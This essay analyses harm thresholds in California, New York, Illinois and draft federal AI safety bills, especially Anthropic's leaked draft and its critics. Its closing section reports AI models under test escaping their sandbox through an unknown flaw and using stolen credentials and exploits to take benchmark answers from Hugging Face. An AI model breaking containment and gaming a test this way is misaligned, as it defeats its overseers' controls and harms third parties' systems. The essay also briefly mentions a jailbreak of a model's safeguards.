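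From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without paying a fee and filing a disclosure statement that gives its addresses, main owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The act therefore forbids developers from operating some models because of missing paperwork, but it has no matching rule for a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

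The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) uses the same definition ("more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion) but would forbid a large developer to use or deploy a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The only remedy the bill itself provides is a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which a company with billions in revenue might decide to pay. The threshold is much lower for chatbots that minors are likely to use, where the death or bodily injury of a single child would have to be reported to the attorney general. The legislative tracker *Illinois Senate Bill SB3261* (LegiPlex, 2026) shows the bill's introduction and referral on 3 February 2026 and nothing after that.

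SB 3444 uses the figure for the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines critical harm as death or serious injury to "100 or more people", or damages to "rights in property" of $1 billion or more. A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release.

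OpenAI backed SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints a Wired article in which several AI policy experts called the bill more extreme than anything OpenAI had supported before. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill went to a Senate panel on AI and social media on 18 February, and as of April it had gone no further.

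### Why 50, and why $1 billion

None of the California or Illinois texts explains its number. None of SB 53's sixteen legislative findings mentions 50 people or $1 billion. SB 1047's findings refer to weapons of mass destruction but don't specify an amount of destruction. A June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), defended that bill's ban as applying only to "extreme cases". The phrase suggests the scale the committee had in mind, but it doesn't explain why $500 million was extreme and $300 million was not.

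Drafters may have given their reasons for these numbers in hearings, letters or private negotiations. One guess is that the numbers came more from bargaining than from calculation, because they are round and California's casualty figure fell by half within a single year's session.

If 100 casualties and $1 billion are equally serious, each casualty is worth $10 million; at 50 casualties, each is worth $20 million. US regulators commonly value a prevented death at a little over $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule, so the older pair of 100 casualties and $1 billion is close to ordinary practice. But casualties here include serious injuries, which regulators value at much less than deaths, and there is no sign in the texts that anyone made this calculation.

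California has no routine procedure for revising its casualty and damage thresholds. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the thresholds. The law also doesn't adjust the $1 billion for inflation, so the damage threshold will become slightly easier to meet each year as prices rise.

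### What the figure does in each law

| Law or bill | Harm figure | What the figure does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | Helps define the risk that bars a release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion | Defines the risks a developer must assess and write about; helps define incidents to report and whistleblowing the law protects | Law since September 2025 |
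| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more casualties, or at least $1 billion | Defines the risk that bars deployment | Replaced by the amended text |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Defines the risks that disclosure rules cover | Enforcement from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | As in SB 53, with yearly audits of compliance | Law since July 2026; audits from 2028 |
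| Illinois SB 3261 | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Defines risks to write about, and the risk that bars use or deployment | Referred in February 2026; no later step on record by June |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more, or at least $1 billion | Marks the harms for which a developer can escape liability | With a Senate panel as of April 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Sets the minimum risk for a blocking order | Never introduced |

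How lenient a threshold is depends on the legal consequences of reaching it. In a disclosure law, a high threshold does the public fairly little harm. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't produce an estimate of deaths, and the developer will usually write about the danger without working out whether 30 people or 3,000 might die. If it is unsure whether a risk meets the threshold, it can include the risk by adding a few pages.

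The same figure would be a very lenient trigger for incident reports, because developers would not have to report anything until more than 50 people had been hurt. California's drafters avoided this by adding other triggers, such as a loss of control that injures even one person. Anthropic's framework later proposed similar triggers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

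Whether a developer must report an incident probably still depends on the figure in some cases. Suppose criminals use a model to help them make a chemical weapon and 20 people die. Nobody has lost control of the model or stolen its weights, so the developer would have to report the attack only if it counted as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not explicitly require this harm itself to exceed 50 casualties, though that is the more natural reading. SB 3261 removes the doubt by including the figures in the equivalent clause.

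Penalties depend on the threshold only indirectly. Whether or not anyone is hurt, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or breaking the developer's own safety framework. A disaster with 500 casualties would bring no fine under SB 53 if the developer had followed all of these rules.

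Raising the threshold in a disclosure law or a blocking power protects fewer people, but raising it in a liability shield such as SB 3444 protects more. Under that bill, if a terrorist used a model to make a chemical weapon that seriously injured 99 people, the victims could sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. If the weapon seriously injured 100, they could not, provided the developer had published its documents and had not been reckless. A threshold of 500 would let more victims sue, while California's 50 would have shielded developers in more cases than the 100 the bill's sponsor chose.

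### From a disclosure rule to a power to block

Anthropic would later defend its threshold by pointing to California law, which uses the same numbers. Under SB 53, however, the developer applies the definition to its own model, usually with no one arguing against it. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove to a judge that the definition was met, against opposition from the developer's lawyers. Doubt about the size of a risk, which adds a paragraph to a safety document in California, could defeat the government's case in court and leave the model on the market.

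Exceptions would also become more important. SB 53 does not count a risk from information that is publicly available, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). In a disclosure law, this exception mostly spares developers from writing about information anyone could find in a library. If Anthropic's draft copied it, a developer could cite textbooks and journal articles in court and argue that its model had added nothing to them. The government would then have to show what the model contributed beyond the published material, which is a hard scientific question even without a deadline.

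The weakest objection to the draft concerns the size of its threshold. New York legislators voted for a deployment ban that began at 100 casualties, and SB 3261 would use the same figures as Anthropic's draft. The word "imminent" also has a precedent. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to seek a model's shutdown or deletion only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". But that condition included no casualty figure, and it limited what the state could do about a violation. The developer's duty not to release a dangerous model applied whether or not the danger was imminent.

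The RAISE Act as first passed barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of 100 casualties, so a developer would have broken the law on the day it released one. Politico's account of Anthropic's draft mentions no such ban. Under the draft as reported, releasing that model would have been lawful until a judge ordered the developer to stop.

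## Anthropic's case for the threshold and what it later conceded

In a statement posted after the leak, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the harm threshold's figures came from California law. He said the threshold neither absolves companies of liability nor restricts "any of the other tools that the government has to protect the public", but conceded that the figures may need to change. He wrote more about how hard it should be for the Commerce Department to get a blocking order than about the threshold, and that discussion contains the better arguments for a high bar.

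Anthropic's appeal to California is partly reasonable. Three states have put the same figures into law, so developers know them. Using them in a federal law would spare companies a second definition of catastrophe and Congress a fight over the number. But those state laws mainly require disclosure, so they are weak support for limiting when a model can be blocked.

Amodei's own account further weakens California's law as a precedent for the threshold. In a long post on X on 7 December 2026, he answered a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. He wrote that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which fed into SB 53, and that the bill's author then had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation of the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). By his account, SB 53 was the most that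 California would pass in 2025, and Anthropic did not regard it as the right standard even then. The compromise may not have affected the casualty figure, though, since that figure fell from 100 to 50 that year, which made the law stricter.

Cimino did not develop his point about liability, but it could provide a principled argument for a high threshold. Lawsuits can deal with harms of ordinary size, but no company could pay for harm beyond a certain size, so the government needs a way to prevent it. The threshold would separate harms that money can settle from those it cannot. This works fairly well for property, because a rich developer could pay for $300 million of wrecked equipment. It works badly for deaths, because compensation cannot restore lives, whether 40 people die or 60.

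Cimino's claim about other tools is accurate only if he meant the threshold alone, because the draft would take tools away by barring suspensions by other departments. His separate assurance that export controls would survive is relevant to the argument about abuse but does not help Anthropic's side.

### The fear of abuse

Cimino called the power to stop a model substantial and said it "should be guarded against abuse". An official who held it could use the mere threat of an order to win a contract dispute or punish criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who criticized the draft's rules on evaluators, gave Anthropic partial credit for this reason.

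Anthropic had already dealt with such an official. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In March 2026, after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label marks a supplier as a danger to national security and lets the department exclude it from contracts. Federal agencies began to remove Claude, and business partners began to reconsider their agreements with Anthropic.

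Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its speech. On 26 March, US District Judge Rita Lin paused the designation. She found that nothing in the statute supported "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Her order was preliminary, and in a parallel case three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, MeriTalk reported. The administration has consistently defended the designation as a lawful security measure. On 30 July, Lin was still hearing arguments on a final judgment, according to Lawfare.

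The second episode was closer to the draft bill's subject. On 10 June, Amodei called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, in an essay covered by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, and Anthropic took them offline. Lutnick used export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called applying it to the mere use of a model unprecedented.

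The government's stated reason was a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way to get the model to ignore its safeguards. Mowshowitz traces the decision to a call from Amazon to the White House and calls from at least five other companies to senior officials. In *The Once and Future Fable 2*, he writes that Anthropic had less than 24 hours from Amazon's first call and no details of anything worrying that had actually happened. Anthropic had warned when it released the model that such jailbreaks were possible.

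The decision followed little formal procedure. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed it and that the law required no such review. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. One of them was Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The members worried about the precedent for regulating frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* quotes an open letter, signed by dozens of researchers and technology workers, that said the risk was not real. EFF, a digital rights group, called export controls "uniquely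 susceptible to abuse" and left open whether these controls were meant as punishment.

At the end of June, Commerce withdrew the controls entirely but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### What kind of bar the fear supports

These events make a good case for requiring evidence and a judge, but a much weaker one for the number 50, because neither dispute, as reported, depended on how many people a model might hurt. If the draft had set the threshold at 10 casualties and kept everything else, Commerce would still have needed to prove in June that a jailbreak created a foreseeable, imminent danger to life, and there is little sign that it had the proof.

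A high threshold does give some protection against officials looking for a pretext to stop a model. Every frontier model poses some modest danger, and officials can exaggerate a modest danger more easily than a catastrophe. Anthropic made a version of this argument about the jailbreak, saying that if the government applied the same standard to the whole industry, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026). That is a sound objection to treating any flaw in a model's safeguards as grounds for stopping it, but it does not show why the threshold should be 50 casualties when 20 would exclude most of the same flaws.

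The draft would also have done little about the abuse that Anthropic had suffered. Lutnick acted under export control law, and Cimino promised that the draft would leave export controls alone. The supply chain designation did not suspend a model, so the draft's bar on suspensions would not obviously have applied. An administration that wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept using both. Only an administration that used the draft's new process would have had to show a judge a risk to more than 50 people.

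Someone who mainly feared executive abuse would want Congress to limit those older powers. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* comes close to this position. It argues that frontier AI raises questions so large that the Constitution leaves them to Congress, which should settle them soon.

### Block first or argue first

Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is a serious danger, "especially abuse of threats", but he would rather the government had a formal power to block a model at once, which the developer could quickly challenge in court. He points out that the government can already take a model down first and argue later, as it did with Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that he thinks permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology.

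Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described the same gap in the week after the shutdown. The government had shown that it could stop a model and was willing to, but nobody had settled who should decide, what evidence should be enough, or how the public would know that the decision was justified. A statute could answer all three questions. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Such a request is harder to check than a formal ban because the developer has no order to challenge. A formal power would not end private requests, but it would give developers a better way to respond, since they could tell officials to use the statute if the danger is real.

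While a judge decides, the draft could leave a dangerous model on the market, and Mowshowitz's plan could keep a harmless one off it. He thinks the first mistake is much worse because some of the possible harms are permanent. The events of 2026 give some idea of how long a harmless model might be kept off the market. Lin paused the Pentagon's designation within the month, which is encouraging for review after the fact. But another court left restrictions in place, and four months later Anthropic was still waiting for a final ruling. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, and Commerce itself ended the controls. Court review would have to be much faster to protect a developer well, and Congress could set a deadline of a few days in the law.

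In his December post, Amodei defended court review on different grounds, offering it as an example of a position that looks like corporate self-interest but in his view is not. He argued that an agency tends to become more rigorous when it has to justify its decisions to a judge. A blanket power to block models sounds stricter, but he argued that an agency with arbitrary power may become lax about what it approves because it never has to develop a disciplined procedure.

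He gave no example of such an agency. His argument fits a licensing system, where products can't be sold until an agency approves them, better than it fits his company's draft. Under the draft, developers would release models without asking permission, and Commerce would have to justify its decision only if it wanted to block one. At least under the reported terms, no judge would review a decision not to block a model, so officials would have a reason to be careful about blocking models but not about allowing them.

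### What could pass

Amodei's other defence is political and draws on his experience with California's SB 1047, which he called formative. He had concluded early that the governor would almost certainly veto that bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of the large companies detested it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as one. He worked on the bill for many hours a day over several weeks, drafting alternative versions and trying to talk the industry out of its opposition. He believes he nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and the governor vetoed it.

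He thinks safety advocates made things worse by pushing a bill that was too strong and turning it into a partisan cause on social media, which helped create the coalition that fought AI regulation through 2025 and 2026. This view easily leads to support for a high threshold, although he did not draw the connection. If a demanding bill fails and unites its opponents, a modest one that passes is worth more, and legislators can strengthen it later.

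The record partly supports him. California's ban on releasing dangerous models was vetoed, and New York's was removed under threat of a veto. But his account makes Anthropic's caution sound more tactical than it was. In his August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, quoted by Campus Technology, he wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", and that some remaining provisions seemed "concerning or ambiguous to us". Anthropic had its own doubts about the bill, including about the power to seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

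Opposition to regulation remained strong in 2026. Mowshowitz says that people worried about AI usually push for lower thresholds and the industry for higher ones. Some opponents wanted no new regulator at all. In August, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to assume all regulation slows technology, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei's later proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

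Anthropic has sometimes been willing to accept stricter rules than its competitors. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. This is evidence against the simplest cynical view, that the company always wants the weakest rule available.

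The Senate negotiations are harder to reconcile with Amodei's account. Thune, one of the three senators working on the bipartisan bill, leads the Republican majority, so the bill had a better chance of passing than most. On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). But sources told Punchbowl, an outlet that covers Congress, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. According to Newsquawk, which relayed the story, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power".

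If the story's anonymous sources were right, Anthropic was partly responsible for the limit on what could pass, because a Republican leader was prepared to consider a power over AI models that the company did not want. But the phrase describing that power is unclear. If it meant that Commerce could stop models by its own order, Anthropic's objection was consistent with its draft, which lets only a judge do so. If it meant a standing right to ask a court for injunctions, Anthropic was resisting something close to what its draft offered. Either way, Anthropic was also asking for more disclosure than the bill contained.

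Timing also weakens Amodei's argument. He published the framework because, he wrote, by mid-2026 AI and the political climate had both changed enough for legislators to move beyond transparency rules to rules that require testing and can actually block releases. Yet the draft took its figures from a law California negotiated in 2025, before that change. Even if he was right about what could pass in 2025, the number his team used may be outdated.

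### What Anthropic conceded

In October, Cimino made one concession on the threshold, writing that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be "as strong as it can be". He did not say the figures were wrong or propose others. He must have meant that the figures might come down, since a higher threshold would weaken the standard.

He was similarly open about the burden on Commerce. He defended requiring it to meet a "meaningful standard" in court, but said the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. Whether the government could act when needed is a fair test of the whole provision. He promised to discuss the point further but did not commit to a particular change.

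His firmest promise was that the revised preemption language would make clearer that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. He said the draft had included preemption because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a safety law that did not also limit regulation.

Amodei's much longer post in December did not mention the threshold or Cimino's offer to reconsider its figures. He said that his team should not have packaged the language in a form that looked like a complete bill and that the text on preemption was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He had told the team to go ahead after congressional offices asked for the framework in legislative form, but he had not read the result. He said the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law, for which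 he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

Amodei now wrote that Anthropic had not even meant the draft to open a negotiation. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the draft's policies. Amodei may well be describing his own intentions accurately, but the congressional staff who received the text had no way to know them.

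He also restated what Anthropic would support from then on: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI, and a power to block models on safety grounds. He did not say how large a risk would justify blocking a model. In his view, federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. EconoTimes reports that he regarded the company's position as unchanged despite the flaws in the draft.

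Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative language again. He thought an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on for their own bills might work better. In that case Anthropic might never publish a revised threshold, and readers could infer its preferred figure only from the bills it endorsed and the amendments it requested.

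## The critics' case that the bar is too high

Most of the public anger in October 2026 was about the 50-death threshold. Lawyers and researchers who follow AI legislation closely were more troubled by what else the Commerce Department would have to prove, who would supply its evidence, and whether anyone could tighten the rules later. Lowering the threshold would partly address the public's complaint but do much less about these other concerns.

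Little of the criticism came from Congress, at least in public. The cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reported that the preemption of state laws was already dividing Democrats on Capitol Hill, but mentioned no dispute there about the threshold. Hashim counts Alex Bores, the New York state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, among the draft's critics.

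### Fifty people as an acceptable toll

The threshold appeared in the fourth paragraph of Politico's article, and Barry Malone complained on X that Politico had buried its lead. His post had 295,000 views by the time Johnstone (2026) reproduced it in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*. Johnstone concluded that Anthropic's executives would accept exactly 50 deaths to release a model. In the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026) asked how many casualties AI has to threaten before the danger counts as catastrophic. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) described critics as objecting to technology firms dictating "acceptable body counts".

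Johnstone also divides $1 billion by 50 and accuses Anthropic of valuing a human life at $20 million. That is about twice the value US regulators use, so by her method Anthropic would value life more highly than they do. Her method is flawed, though, because changes that make models easier to block can move the result in either direction. If Congress cut the casualty figure to 10, the result would rise to $100 million a life, but if it cut the damage figure to $100 million, the result would fall to $2 million.

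Civic Shout's *Tell Congress*, an online petition, makes the argument better. It concedes that the threshold refers to predicted harm, and asks why officials should have to predict a catastrophe of that size before they can take preventive action. A credible forecast of 40 deaths would be reason enough to pull most products off the market. The petition adds that nobody would let a drug company decide how many people its product may harm before regulators step in.

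American drug law partly supports the petition. It lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately, with a hearing afterwards, if the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health", without specifying a number of patients. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. But drug regulators also approve medicines that they expect to kill a few patients, because those medicines save many more. Officials can therefore still tolerate some deaths when the law sets no number, and they decide case by case how much harm is too much.

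Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the best reply to the charge that the threshold implies an acceptable toll. He writes that a threshold for one power "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". Many laws work this way. For example, federal law lets the attorney general help state police investigate a mass killing, defined as three or more killings in a single incident, without implying that two killings are acceptable.

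State police can investigate a double murder without federal help, so the higher federal threshold for murder leaves no gap in enforcement. Under Anthropic's draft, however, no other federal agency could suspend a model over a risk to 40 people, and it is uncertain whether a state court could. The headlines about 50 free deaths misstated the threshold, but they were close to a real problem, because the draft might leave nobody able to act in advance against a smaller danger.

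Cutting the number to 10 would narrow that gap without closing it, and would not satisfy people who object to a company choosing the figure at all. Neely shares that worry, because companies that write their own rules tend to set standards they can meet. The worry applies much less to the figure, which California's legislature had already enacted, than to Anthropic's own decision to attach it to a power to block models.

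### A compromise from an earlier year

Mowshowitz objects instead that the number is out of date. Such thresholds, he writes, "were always a compromise". He says complaints that they were too high were just as valid in earlier years, but opponents of regulation could answer them with claims, some reasonable and others nightmare scenarios, about what a lower threshold might catch. He thinks the balance of power has now changed and that legislators can cite concrete examples, such as the hack of Hugging Face.

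A lower number would answer this objection, and Cimino nearly conceded the objection when he said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. California also halved the casualty figure in 2025 without explanation, which looks like the result of bargaining and supports Mowshowitz's argument.

His point about opponents' scenarios is stronger for this draft than for a broad state law. The traditional worry was that a low threshold would expose ordinary products to drastic action over ordinary accidents, but the draft's list of causes already excludes most of those accidents. A chatbot that gave a few people dangerous medical advice would fall outside the blocking power whether the threshold was 50 deaths or 5. Congress could therefore lower the threshold with much less risk to ordinary products.

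The Hugging Face example, however, is weak support for a lower casualty figure. A hack of a site where developers share models is unlikely to injure anyone, so a threshold of five would exclude it almost as surely as a threshold of 50, unless Commerce could show that the same behaviour was about to cause something much worse. The hack supports acting on dangerous behaviour itself, before anyone can estimate a toll, but that would be a bigger change to the draft than a lower number.

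Critics thought the timing made the draft look worse. Hashim considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though that bill grew out of a June discussion draft, when AI safety mattered less in politics, and Anthropic was circulating its text after a summer of incidents. He fears that a weak federal law would use up the political opportunity and prevent a better law. Mowshowitz accepts that a circulated bill won't contain everything its sponsor wants, but says it shows what the sponsor is asking for. He was troubled that Anthropic would offer this text as a template or anchor as late as September.

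Anchors matter most when people are bargaining over a number. If negotiations start at 50 deaths, a reduction to 30 looks like a concession by industry, even if 30 is still too high. The counterargument is that 50 was already the anchor, because three states had enacted it and any congressional office looking for a definition would have found it without Anthropic's help.

### The conditions around the number

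According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), Mowshowitz used the phrase "absurdly high bar" to describe two conditions other than the 50-death threshold. Officials would have to establish that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

Novara Media also quotes the draft's definition of a catastrophic risk, which settles several points that Politico's paragraph left open. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", as in California, so imminence is an additional condition. The $1 billion refers to property damage, so lost sales probably would not count. The harm must arise from "a single incident", so 20 separate cyberattacks with 10 casualties each would fall short, despite the total of 200. The definition is broad in one respect. It covers a developer's development, storage and use of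 a model as well as its deployment, so an unreleased model could pose a catastrophic risk.

Lowering the threshold to, say, more than five people would let each of the 20 cyberattacks qualify on its own, but it would not change the requirement that no alternative could prevent the harm. A developer facing a blocking order could nearly always propose something milder, such as a better filter, a ban on suspicious accounts or a release limited to vetted customers. Commerce would then have to show that the proposal would fail. A judge should not take a useful model away from millions of people when a filter would prevent the harm. But the requirement makes sense only if someone can order the developer to install the filter, and the reported terms do not clearly give Commerce or the court that power.

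Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, listed the burden on Commerce among nine complaints about Anthropic's recent conduct. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin grants that the draft has good provisions but says it "seems to create an enormously high bar" for the executive branch. Hashim makes much the same complaint. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, points out that the final choice would rest with one judge.

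Three steps have to succeed before the government can stop a dangerous model. The evaluator has to notice the danger and report it, Commerce has to decide to sue, and the judge has to agree. If each step independently had a 70% chance of success when a danger was real, the government would stop about one dangerous model in three. The 70% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why critics who had read the procedure worried about it more than about the threshold.

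The casualty threshold would hardly matter for biological weapons. Any pathogen worth going to court over could plausibly harm far more than 50 people, so the developer's lawyers would have little reason to argue about the size of the harm. They would argue about whether anyone was close to making the pathogen and whether better safeguards would stop them. Commerce might struggle to prove its case on those points before an attack, and cutting the threshold to one casualty would not make that easier.

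Calvin objects that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. That instruction could make a lower threshold less strict in practice than it looks in the statute. If Congress lowered the threshold to 10 casualties and kept the instruction, Commerce could bring more cases. But in the new cases it would be asking a judge to disrupt a service that millions use because of a risk to a dozen people, and the judge might well refuse most of them.

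Mowshowitz goes further and doubts that the ordinary weighing of harms against benefits suits frontier AI at all. Cimino had compared the procedure to emergency action over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are "ordinary amounts of danger", where such weighing makes sense, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to give irreversible harm extra weight, and the draft could say so in a sentence. It less clearly justifies dropping the balance altogether, because the same power would cover a cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment, a terrible but repairable loss.

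Charlie Bullock's objection concerns the audits that come before the threshold is applied. Because evaluators could certify themselves, he expects them to compete for developers' business by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator could seek repeat business without lying, by running fewer tests or accepting the developer's assurance that a safeguard worked. Commerce would then receive no warning, and the threshold would never apply, wherever Congress had set it.

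The draft may also make lenient evaluations harder for outsiders to detect. Civic Shout says the draft would shield certain AI safety records from public information requests. Some secrecy is necessary because a full evaluation could contain instructions for a weapon, and Civic Shout's own petition asks Congress to protect sensitive security details. But the public has to rely more on evaluators who aren't licensed as more of the records are closed.

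There are good reasons to start with light rules on evaluators and introduce licences gradually. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and a strict licensing system might leave developers with nobody qualified to hire in the first year. It would also let officials decide who gets to examine a company they dislike, which is a serious concern after the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. Tech Times UK notes that being paid by a developer does not by itself prove an evaluator biased. But these reasons do not justify a law that never introduces licences, especially when Anthropic's own framework had warned that developers might shop for lenient evaluators and had suggested remedies.

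Hashim, one of the critics, judged the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Those provisions could reduce how often the government needs to block a model, but they don't make it easier to block one when the need arises.

### Standards that only Congress could change

Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on independent auditing of frontier AI, as saying that if a federal law preempts many state safety laws, its drafters should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Anthropic's draft would preempt many state safety laws without creating such a regime, so any improvement would require another act of Congress.

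Hashim calls this indefensible given what Anthropic says about the speed of AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help, might arrive the following year. Congress rarely moves that fast. For example, it has kept the minimum amount for certain federal lawsuits between citizens of different states at $75,000 since 1996.

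A lower number would give more protection at the start, but it would be just as fixed as a higher one. The list of causes would probably become outdated sooner than the number. Politico's version already omits chemical weapons, and if a new kind of danger appeared in 2028, Commerce could not seek a blocking order over it, even if it were forecast to kill thousands of people. State legislatures might write a law to address it, but the draft was written to stop them from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

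The critics tended to overlook that fixing the threshold in statute protects against political misuse. An agency that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, so an administration hostile to AI regulation could raise it until the blocking power was useless. An administration hostile to a particular company could lower it just before taking that company to court. Congress could keep most of this protection and still meet Purser's objection by letting Commerce add causes or tighten standards through a public process, while allowing only Congress to weaken them.

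The other way to answer this criticism is to let states keep their own laws. Preemption seems to have influenced Mowshowitz's overall verdict more than the federal threshold did. Novara Media reports his early view that the bill would leave people less safe than if legislators did "nothing". By 27 October he put it more mildly, writing that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some places and fell short of it in others, but was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would displace so much state law. Novara Media also names Purser, Calvin and Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, among those who said the draft would weaken existing safeguards.

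Anthropic soon moved towards the critics on this point. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, that the company had told the governor California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. The draft leaked less than two weeks earlier would have prevented state courts from suspending a model over a catastrophic risk. If a federal law let California seek such orders, a mistake in the federal threshold would matter much less, because the state could set a lower one and go to court itself.

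## Which harms would reach 50 casualties or $1 billion

In 2026, AI agents broke into several computer systems, and families sued OpenAI over deaths that they blamed on its chatbot. Neither reached the draft bill's threshold. The break-ins had a cause listed in the draft, but no injuries have been reported. The deaths did not come from a listed cause, so Commerce could not have gone to court over them under the draft, however many people had died. Some of the best-known attacks of the past forty years would also have missed the threshold.

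### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the filters that normally stop dangerous cyber activity switched off. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database.

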